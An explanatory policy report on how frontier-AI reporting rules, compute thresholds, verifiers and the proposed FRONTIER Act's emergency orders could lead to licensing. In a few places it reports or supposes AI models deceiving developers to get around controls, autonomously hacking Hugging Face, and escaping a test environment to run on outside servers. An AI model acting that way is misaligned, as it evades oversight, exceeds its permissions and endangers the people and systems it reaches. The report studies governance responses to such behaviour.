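# Government Visibility into Private AI Training: How Reporting Rules Could Inform Later Licensing Decisions

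## Training runs, reporting duties and licenses

Governments have begun to require or request information from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The European Union and several US states already have such rules, and the US Congress is considering more. Most of the rules impose a reporting duty, which means that the company must give the government specified information but does not need permission to continue its work. A license is official permission that a company must have to lawfully do something, such as train or release a model. Some supporters of reporting see it as a way to learn whether licenses are necessary, which is also why some opponents fear it.

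Reports are meant to give a government visibility into who is training advanced models, what resources they use, and what tests of those models show. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal from researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, kept visibility separate from control. It proposed three things: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and some means of making companies comply. Licensing was only one way to secure compliance, and a regulator with power to punish violations was another, so a government could collect reports for years without ever issuing a license.

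### What happens in a training run

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets them. The developer assembles a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. This stage, called pre-training, can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

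Developers don't program a model's abilities directly, so they rely on forecasts before training and test results afterwards. Even a government with all of the developer's information would therefore have incomplete knowledge of the model. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed.

### Estimating training compute

Most of these laws decide whom they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the laws count a total, not a speed. A compute threshold is an amount above which a legal duty applies. For language models the usual estimate is

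training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

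Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20% above the 10²⁶ threshold in several US laws and bills. Training it on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below that threshold. Both runs would far exceed 10²⁵, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

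The formula gives the same result as an official example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* cites a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, to which the European Commission assigns 7.5 × 10²² operations. A developer can also calculate the total by multiplying the hours its chips ran by the operations each performed per hour. In another Commission example, a one-billion-parameter model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, the trillion-parameter run would need about 68 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 100,000 chips.

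The two methods can give different totals. A one-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10²³ operations by the formula, more than five times the text in the trillion-parameter example. The chip-hours probably include work that the formula leaves out, so a law has to define what counts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of these models, adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications to the original run.

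In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it chose compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, and because companies can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission also concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its great practical advantage is that a developer can calculate it from its plans before training starts, when there is no model to test. A government can therefore use compute to decide which developers to question, but not to judge how dangerous their models will be.

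### What developers know and governments do not

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a company could disclose before a run begins:

- the expected start and end dates, and the expected compute;
- what the training data contains, for instance whether it includes biological sequences;
- the capability the company expects, and whether that approaches any risk threshold it has set for itself;
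- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and how it gets its power;
- security measures against theft and sabotage;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

Belfield argues that companies already have all this information, so writing it down would cost little compared with the run itself. Until recently, a government would first hear of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Officials could also check the items against one another, since dates, compute, data and predicted capability should roughly fit together, and ask about any mismatch. The argument is strongest for plans such as dates and chips. Predictions of capability are less certain, and Belfield accepts that training runs produce surprises. Companies also have reasons to keep dates and compute secret, since these reveal costs and release plans to competitors.

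Outsiders can learn a little of this on their own. Satellite images may show a cluster's gas turbines or its connection to a power plant, but compute is harder to estimate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), relies on the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House that spring, was not among them. Readers can't tell from the list alone whether Mythos fell below that threshold or Epoch AI had no estimate for it, though Anthropic would know how much compute it used.

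### When a government can ask

Before training, a government can obtain only plans and forecasts. EU reporting duties can apply at this stage. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the provider expects it to. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise states that the duty applies when the model is being developed. During training, the developer can add interim test results and any departures from its forecasts.

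The next opportunity comes before internal use. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research before any customer sees it, and a rule that applies only at release doesn't cover that period. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The SAFE AI Act, a rival House proposal, would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

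The government can ask for finished test results before a model's release or for an account of what went wrong after an incident. Waiting gives it better evidence but leaves less that it can still prevent. The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as theft of or unauthorized access to a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control over the model, or certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives were at imminent risk. California's usual limit is 15 days, according to CSIS.

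### From notification to license

Governments can attach powers of very different strength to any of these moments. The weakest is notification, in which the company tells the government that something has happened or soon will, and can continue without a reply. In the EU, the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

Registration puts a company on an official list, and working without an entry is illegal. Under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. ("Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.) Unlike a license, the registration section includes no step at which an official approves or refuses, so the company meets the requirement by filing and doesn't have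 to wait for anyone to read the statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about any particular model.

Regular reporting requires developers to disclose more, and to do so repeatedly. Under the same bill, every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments and their results, before or at release. The government would therefore have no guaranteed time to read the report before the model came out. Officials would have to review each incident report from a developer, but here too the developer could proceed without waiting for a response. The duty would still be enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

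The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside checks on AI developers. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also retain an independent verifier, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework was good enough. Companies would have to give both access to their records, systems and staff. The developers themselves would not need a license. A critical finding would not by itself halt a model, so work could continue if officials ignored it.

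The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days unless renewed on a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the final order. A verifier who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, so the finding could lead directly to a restriction. The company could proceed until it received an order, which it would then have to obey, and the restriction would expire unless the government acted again.

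Other proposals include similar powers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An order to halt is little use if nobody can carry it out, so the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

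Unlike a reporting rule, a licensing rule bars a company from proceeding until the government approves. The company must apply and supply whatever evidence the rules require. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Anderljung and colleagues also raised the possibility of licensing development, which would require approval before the training run.

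In practice, reporting duties and licenses differ in who bears the consequences when officials are slow or uninformed. Suppose an agency has too few staff to understand a new model in the month before its planned release. Under a reporting duty, even one backed by a power to halt releases, the developer can go ahead unless officials learn enough in time to justify an order. Under a license, the developer must wait until officials are satisfied, even if the model is harmless.

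A rule's label does not always show whether a developer needs permission to proceed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory evaluation before release in which the evaluator cannot block the model and the developer may ship if the government misses its deadline. The Institute observes that the requirement would bind only as far as the testing agency's capacity allowed. In de facto licensing, by contrast, no law requires permission, but companies do not proceed without it.

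### From the 2023 order to December 2026

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced federal reporting for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California enacted its reporting law that September. The same month, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed making federal evaluation a condition of sale, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). New York's governor signed a reporting law similar to California's in December 2025. In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 set up what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) calls a "voluntary pre-release review framework". The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and its sponsor, Lori Trahan,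 later revised it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline on November 19, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Congress had passed none of these three bills as of early December 2026.

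## How information from reports can lead to a licensing decision

A report restricts a company only when someone with legal power acts on it. A legislature can pass a licensing law in response to reports, or an agency can use them as the evidence it needs to write rules. A register of developers can become the list of companies that need permits. A report about one model can lead to an order suspending that model. Officials can also use existing laws, such as export controls, to act on what they learn.

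The FRONTIER Act is relevant to all five routes. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It began as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which they released in June.

### Persuading a legislature

To require a license, Congress needs the votes and a law that the courts will uphold. It does not have to prove first that a model is dangerous. Reports can influence its decision, but no particular report is necessary or sufficient.

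In July 2026 an OpenAI model, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A month later Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a committee to add language on containing models to that act in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

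Neither response depended on a reporting duty. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI gave its own account five days later. A legal duty would matter more for an incident with no outside victim to disclose it, such as a model that escapes its test environment and does no damage.

Even then, Congress might learn little about an incident unless officials had already acted on it. Under the July bill, incident reports would go to the Commerce Department in confidence, and from January 2028 Congress would get an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. Legislators could learn that developers had lost control of six models, for example, but not which developers or why. (A committee could demand more, by subpoena if necessary.) By contrast, the Secretary of Commerce would have to send Congress a copy of any emergency order, with the reasons for it, within three days.

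The June draft of the bill gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The July bill cut this to 72 hours and added the power to suspend a model. The sponsors had been revising the draft for seven weeks, so the Hugging Face attack can't explain every change. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also included protections for whistleblowers and a three-year preemption clause, under which federal law would override some state laws. The July bill dropped the whistleblower protections. It limited preemption to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but removed the time limit. In statements carried by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the new version "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Nat Purser of AVERI welcomed the narrower preemption.

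Trahan's later revision left stronger state laws in place, Hashim and colleagues report. It kept the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally sponsored it, though Trahan said the two were still talking. If the revision became law, California or New York could keep collecting reports under their own rules and act on them before Congress did.

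### Supplying the evidence for rules

An agency can write binding rules only if a statute lets it. The July bill would give that power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to publish each proposed rule, take public comments and explain the final version. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which large developers explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The requirements would have to cover matters such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and how a company decides whether to release a model, though the company would still make that decision.

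The Under Secretary could also change who is covered. The legal test is whether a threshold covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't. Reports would be useful evidence for this. For example, if no model trained with less than 3 × 10²⁶ operations had ever shown a dangerous capability, the Under Secretary could justify tripling the compute threshold from 10²⁶.

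The Under Secretary could not act on evidence that the thresholds are too high, because he or she "may by regulation increase" them but not lower them. Suppose a better training method gives a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations the abilities that used to take 10²⁶. That model would fall outside the law, however dangerous it was, and only Congress could change that. If its developer had never trained anything larger, the developer would also not have to report to the government, so officials might not know about the problem.

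Courts review an agency's reasoning for a rule as well as its authority to issue it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and connect it rationally to their decisions. Several years of incident reports would help an agency meet that standard. However, a federal appeals court held in *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that an agency can't base a rule on critical data that only the agency has seen. AI developers' reports often contain trade secrets and details of security weaknesses, and the July bill exempts verifiers' assessments from freedom-of-information requests. This confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but an agency relying on the material in a rulemaking would have to find a way to publish the substance without revealing the secrets.

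The only license the July bill creates is for verifiers, and it gives officials another way to influence standards. An applicant would submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Verifiers would judge developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test leaves a lot of room for judgment, so the methods officials accept could become the working standard for the largest companies.

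A developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to each of the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would give an opinion on that plan within another seven days. The government would receive the main findings and the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original assessment. An official considering tougher rules would then have a record of which recommendations companies had rejected.

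All this requires staff. The draft would have formally established the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and had it write voluntary standards, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the July bill for giving the new Under Secretary no funding, unlike the draft. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the register's cost.

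### Turning a register into a list of permit holders

Registration under the July bill requires only a filing and a fee, so the Under Secretary could not turn a company away for having unsafe models. Congress could change that with a short amendment replacing the requirement that a statement be "filed with" the Under Secretary with a requirement that the Under Secretary approve it.

The register would make such a license easier to run. Officials would already have a current list of companies, with a responsible contact at each and, for private companies, every owner of at least 5%. Companies would renew their entries every year, and sooner if they sold a frontier model. The penalty for operating without an entry would be $10,000 a day, which is small for companies of this size. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules is up to 100 times larger.

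The register would not give Congress a reason to require licenses, since it would contain no information about models or their risks. A government that wanted to license each training run or release would need a second register. A developer that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations but had spent less than $1 billion on AI would not be on the register, even though it would have to report incidents.

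### Suspending one model after one report

The July bill's emergency powers provide the most direct route from a report to a restriction. Suppose a developer in the bill's largest category is testing a new model internally. The model gets past the controls on its test environment and runs on outside servers for two days before engineers stop it. This is a loss of control, so the developer must report it even though nobody has been hurt.

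The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Its report must give the date of the incident, explain why it is critical, and state whether it involved internal use. Regulations could add to this list. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to pass the report to the Secretary, and it includes no power to subpoena the developer.

The Under Secretary can, however, order the company's verifier to do a new assessment, and a critical safety incident is one of the reasons listed in the bill. Even without an order, a verifier that learns of the escape has seven days to send a supplemental report if an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The report must address whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe.

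The legal test for an order is much stricter than the test for a report. The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the "predicate for emergency orders". The bill defines it as a "present or impending" risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from help with weapons, from an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or from the model evading control. A model's escape alone might not qualify. Suppose the verifier in the imagined case discovers that the model had found a working attack on the software that runs a regional power grid, and that copies of the model may still be running elsewhere.

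The table shows how the case could proceed. Where the bill sets no deadline, the date is invented.

| Day | Event | Limit in the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer learns of the escape | None |
| 3 | It reports to the Under Secretary | 72 hours |
| 4 | The Under Secretary orders an assessment | None |
| 14 | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | None |
| 17 | The verifier refers the case to the Secretary | 72 hours after its finding |
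| 18 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, effective at once | None |
| 28 | The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 58 | The Secretary decides the case after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| 60 | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses, on day 63 at the latest |
| 150 | The final order lapses | 90 days, unless renewed |

The Secretary could issue the provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before completing the written finding. Normally the Secretary would first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait, but would have to explain why in writing.

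The written finding for a final order must state the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. At the hearing, the Secretary must give the company all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The initial incident report mainly serves to start the inquiry. It could also be part of the evidence, but it might be only a page long, and the verifier's work would matter more.

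The timetable is tight for the government as well. If the company waits until the last day to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. Once it lapses, the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts.

The company's protections are limited because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, conducts the hearing. An independent judge would normally become involved only after a final order, when the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington. A provisional order could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days with no court review, apart from constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company could not use the ordinary route to court. If the company did sue over a final order, the court could overturn the order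 if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The final order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise, and either side could appeal within 30 days of the judgment.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, so a company that ran a suspended model for 30 days could owe $300 million. Anyone who willfully broke an order could face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

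An emergency order can also work much like a license for one model, because the developer needs an official's agreement to proceed. The Secretary can allow some uses and forbid others, or lift the suspension once the developer adds particular safeguards. The developer can apply to have the order withdrawn and must get an answer within 14 days. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. Unlike a license requirement, the restriction ends unless the Secretary justifies it again every 90 days.

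This route is much less reliable for smaller developers. The Secretary could suspend any frontier model, but only the largest companies would have verifiers with a duty to refer dangerous cases. If a company with $2 billion in revenue reported the same escape, the Under Secretary could not order an assessment, and whoever read the report would have to decide whether to warn the Secretary.

### Using powers the government already has

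The government can also act on a report under existing statutes, without writing an AI rule. Its options depend on the statute.

The Defense Production Act lets the President collect information from industry for national defense, and President Biden relied on it for the reporting rules in his 2023 executive order. It also lets the President require companies to put defense contracts first and allocate scarce materials and services. A government that knew which clusters were training which models could try to use that authority to redirect computing power. But the authority is meant to get things produced, and using it to stop a training run for safety reasons would stretch it considerably.

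Export controls come closer to a license. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require permission, for reasons of national security or foreign policy, to send goods, software or technology abroad. A report that a model is unusually good at cyberattacks could supply the national security reason. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The department doesn't have to take public comments on such controls, and companies can't challenge them under the usual administrative law. The act regulates transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, not training itself, but nearly every frontier developer has foreign customers or staff. In June 2026 the department used export controls to make Anthropic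 withdraw two models.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President broad economic powers after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The threat must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States, so an accident at a California laboratory would fit poorly, and a foreign government's theft of a model would fit better. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company's incident reports showed that it had ignored its published safety framework, the commission could argue that the company had misled its customers and seek an order against it. The commission couldn't create a licensing system for the whole industry.

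In these cases the report helps officials satisfy a test that Congress wrote for another purpose, so a company may face a restriction that isn't in the reporting law. The July bill would partly prevent this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if the government tried another way. But the limit applies only when that risk is the government's reason for acting. Officials could still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign military, and the same report might support either reason.

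### Limits on creating a license by regulation

If the Under Secretary concluded from a year of incident reports that companies should need approval before each release, and added this to the minimum requirements for frameworks, the regulation would probably fail in court. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The July bill requires a framework to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model, which implies that the decision belongs to the developer.

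The agency would also face the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political importance. In 2021 it had ended a national ban on evictions that health officials had based on a general power to prevent the spread of disease. Requiring a federal license for the most valuable products of some of the country's largest companies would very likely count as a major question, and a general power to set "minimum requirements" is not clear authorization. The bill's emergency section further weakens the agency's case, because it indicates that Congress considered when officials should be able to stop a model and chose narrow conditions.

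Agencies sometimes win such cases. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court let the government require vaccination for staff at health facilities that received federal money, because the statute allowed conditions on that money to protect patients. A rule requiring approval for models that federal agencies buy would have a similar basis, but it would not reach a company that sold only to private customers. The Under Secretary would also have clear authority to ask for more detail in incident reports. Regulation alone could greatly extend the government's visibility, but Congress would have to pass a law that explicitly required approval, as the MONITOR Act would, to create a general licensing requirement.

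### The rule against prior restraint

Even Congress must comply with the First Amendment. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed advance review only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to block a film and carried the burden of proof, and the court ruled promptly.

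It is unclear whether this applies to AI models. The best precedent for developers is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that requiring a license to export it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Programmers also write source code partly for other people to read, while a training run produces billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that code can be speech but let the government regulate what the code does when it runs. By that reasoning, a license that depended on whether a model could carry out a cyberattack would be easier to defend than one that depended on the opinions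 the model expressed.

A license's validity also depends on the stage it covers. Running a model on a company's own servers looks more like operating equipment than like speaking. Publishing a model's weights, so that anyone can study and modify them, has a stronger claim to protection as speech. A rule covering both could therefore be valid for running models but not for publishing weights.

If the *Freedman* safeguards applied, the July bill's emergency orders would meet only some of them. The Secretary must act on evidence, bears the burden of proof at the hearing and faces firm deadlines. But the company has to bring the lawsuit, and it normally can't sue for weeks. The bill does let companies raise constitutional claims at any time, so a developer that wanted to publish its weights could challenge a provisional order immediately.

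The safeguards are less demanding when a permit does not depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings because it set clear grounds for refusal and allowed applicants effective review in court. An AI licensing law would have the best chance of being upheld if it followed that pattern, with specific tests of dangerous capability and security, a short deadline and prompt access to a judge. To write such tests, Congress or an agency would have to know which measurements distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

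## The case for gathering information before deciding on licenses

Supporters of collecting information first argue that governments do not yet know enough to write such tests, and will not learn enough without the companies' help. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rules written before anyone understands the risks miss their target. They burden harmless work and overlook real dangers.
2. Officials cannot learn what the risks are without access to what developers know.
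3. Reporting costs little, and a government can end it if it proves useless.
4. Reporting preserves the option of acting later.

If all four are true, a government should require reports now and use them to decide whether licenses are necessary and what applicants should have to prove. The argument fails if waiting for reports would leave the government unable to act before harm occurs.

### The Collingridge dilemma

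The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily control a new technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

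Car exhaust followed this pattern. When the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit discovered in the 1950s that it caused the smog over Los Angeles, drivers, carmakers and oil companies already had reasons to resist limits. Regulators imposed limits only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, as Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016).

Reporting is meant to avoid the dilemma by giving officials some knowledge of a technology's dangers early, while the technology is still easy to control. It can help only with dangers that developers find, or could find by testing, before the technology spreads. A carmaker in 1910, for example, could not have reported the chemistry of smog, because nobody knew it.

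### What governments would collect, and what would come next

Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic applied Collingridge's problem to AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as governments do with inflation and road traffic. Officials would test commercial systems for bias and reliability, follow research papers and benchmark scores, and estimate how much compute published projects had used. One precedent was a 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed between demographic groups.

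Whittlestone and Clark said that officials monitoring AI should generally see only what an ordinary customer could, though they expected some confidential sharing on security. As a next step, they proposed small pilot projects, each tied to a decision that some part of government had to make, because a measurement office might otherwise produce figures that nobody used. They predicted that without such monitoring, AI would keep surprising policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

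Their plan relied on companies continuing to publish. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training compute, which made it much harder to estimate compute from papers. That year Anderljung, Whittlestone and colleagues proposed stronger ways to get information, such as compulsory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. They thought governments could start on these and on safety standards immediately, but that licensing should wait until evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. Even then, they thought it should cover only the riskiest activities. They worried that premature rules would lock early guesses into law, and that regulators without enough expertise would come to depend on the companies they regulated.

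The same paper argues that a license to develop models would also show regulators how companies work, which could help them update the rules faster. Officials therefore don't have to finish learning from reports before they start licensing, although they need some idea of what to ask applicants.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, specified what companies should report and who should see it. Plans for training runs, including the model's design, compute and data, would go only to governments. Test results, accidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own reports. On biology, for example, a company would list all the biological data used in training, report whether the model could explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, and describe how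 it screened customers who wanted such abilities. If a report revealed a new danger, national security officials could propose more tests or new rules. Kolt and colleagues do not say what finding would justify a license.

Supporters of reporting rules cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models at all, as a case of regulators being caught off guard. The omission is good evidence that early rules can overlook important technologies, but weaker evidence that officials need confidential reports. OpenAI had described GPT-3 publicly in 2020, the year before the European Commission published its first draft, so the drafters already had access to information about such models and did not act on it.

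Kolt and colleagues also warn that companies required to disclose their test results may run fewer rigorous tests, especially if the results could be used against them in court. The reporting duty would then reduce what anyone knew about the companies' models. To prevent this, Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbor, which would protect companies from liability arising from what they report.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes furthest in describing what would follow. The paper, which appeared online in July 2025, starts from the 2024 US requirements and shows how each could become a form of control.

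| What companies report at first | What regulators could add | Where it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a large training run | A risk assessment before the run | Approval of each run |
| Security of the training process and weights | Stricter, standardized security levels | Protection against foreign governments, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs | Anonymized reports of chip use to auditors | Inspections |
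| Results of the company's own safety tests | Tests by independent bodies | Approval of each release |

The risk assessment for a training run might be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plants already need one. In the final stage, a company could not train the model unless it satisfied the regulator. Belfield suggests enforcing this by letting only compliant companies accumulate the most advanced chips.

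The path lacks a test for moving from one stage to the next. Belfield says regulators could tighten the requirements as models become more capable and riskier, but does not say which reported results should lead them to require approval, or which would show that notification was enough. Without a test, officials could tighten the rules on schedule whatever the reports contained, or leave them unchanged despite alarming results.

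Belfield's paper also complicates the claim that reporting is easy to reverse, because it predicts that existing structures will "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". A government can repeal a reporting rule, but the officials and auditors who administer it may push for more powers instead. In the United States, President Trump revoked the 2023 order four months after Belfield finished the paper, before any of the later stages had begun. The revocation supports the view that governments can easily undo reporting, but it also means that a reporting rule may not last long enough to inform a license.

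### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued both for the reporting stage and for ending it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, explains why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic already believed that future AI might help people make biological weapons or might itself behave dangerously. It was less sure what form these risks would take, how to test for them and what would reduce them. He cites the Collingridge dilemma and the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs.

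He also draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He writes that if a company sets requirements for future models in advance, the ones that hardly matter may well take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. The 95% figure is illustrative, but he says Anthropic has run into the problem several times. Laws are much harder to revise than company policies, which is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

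Anthropic therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents, and it called for a similar federal law. Legislators could later use that evidence to write narrow rules for the most serious risks. Amodei also cites politics, saying that most policymakers then saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology and that transparency measures "felt like all that was possible".

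By June 2026 he had concluded that the risks were "clearly here" and that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. The essay proposes that:

- a qualified third party, either a government agency or an authorized private body, test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three;
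- the government be able to block or deter the release of a model with unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions;
- developers meet strong security standards, test their own defenses and work with the government against major attackers;
- developers promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Amodei models this on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the comparison suggests a stricter system than his list describes. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, but a government could have the power to block releases without requiring companies to wait for approval. Amodei doesn't say whether companies would have to wait, which would determine whether the system amounted to licensing.

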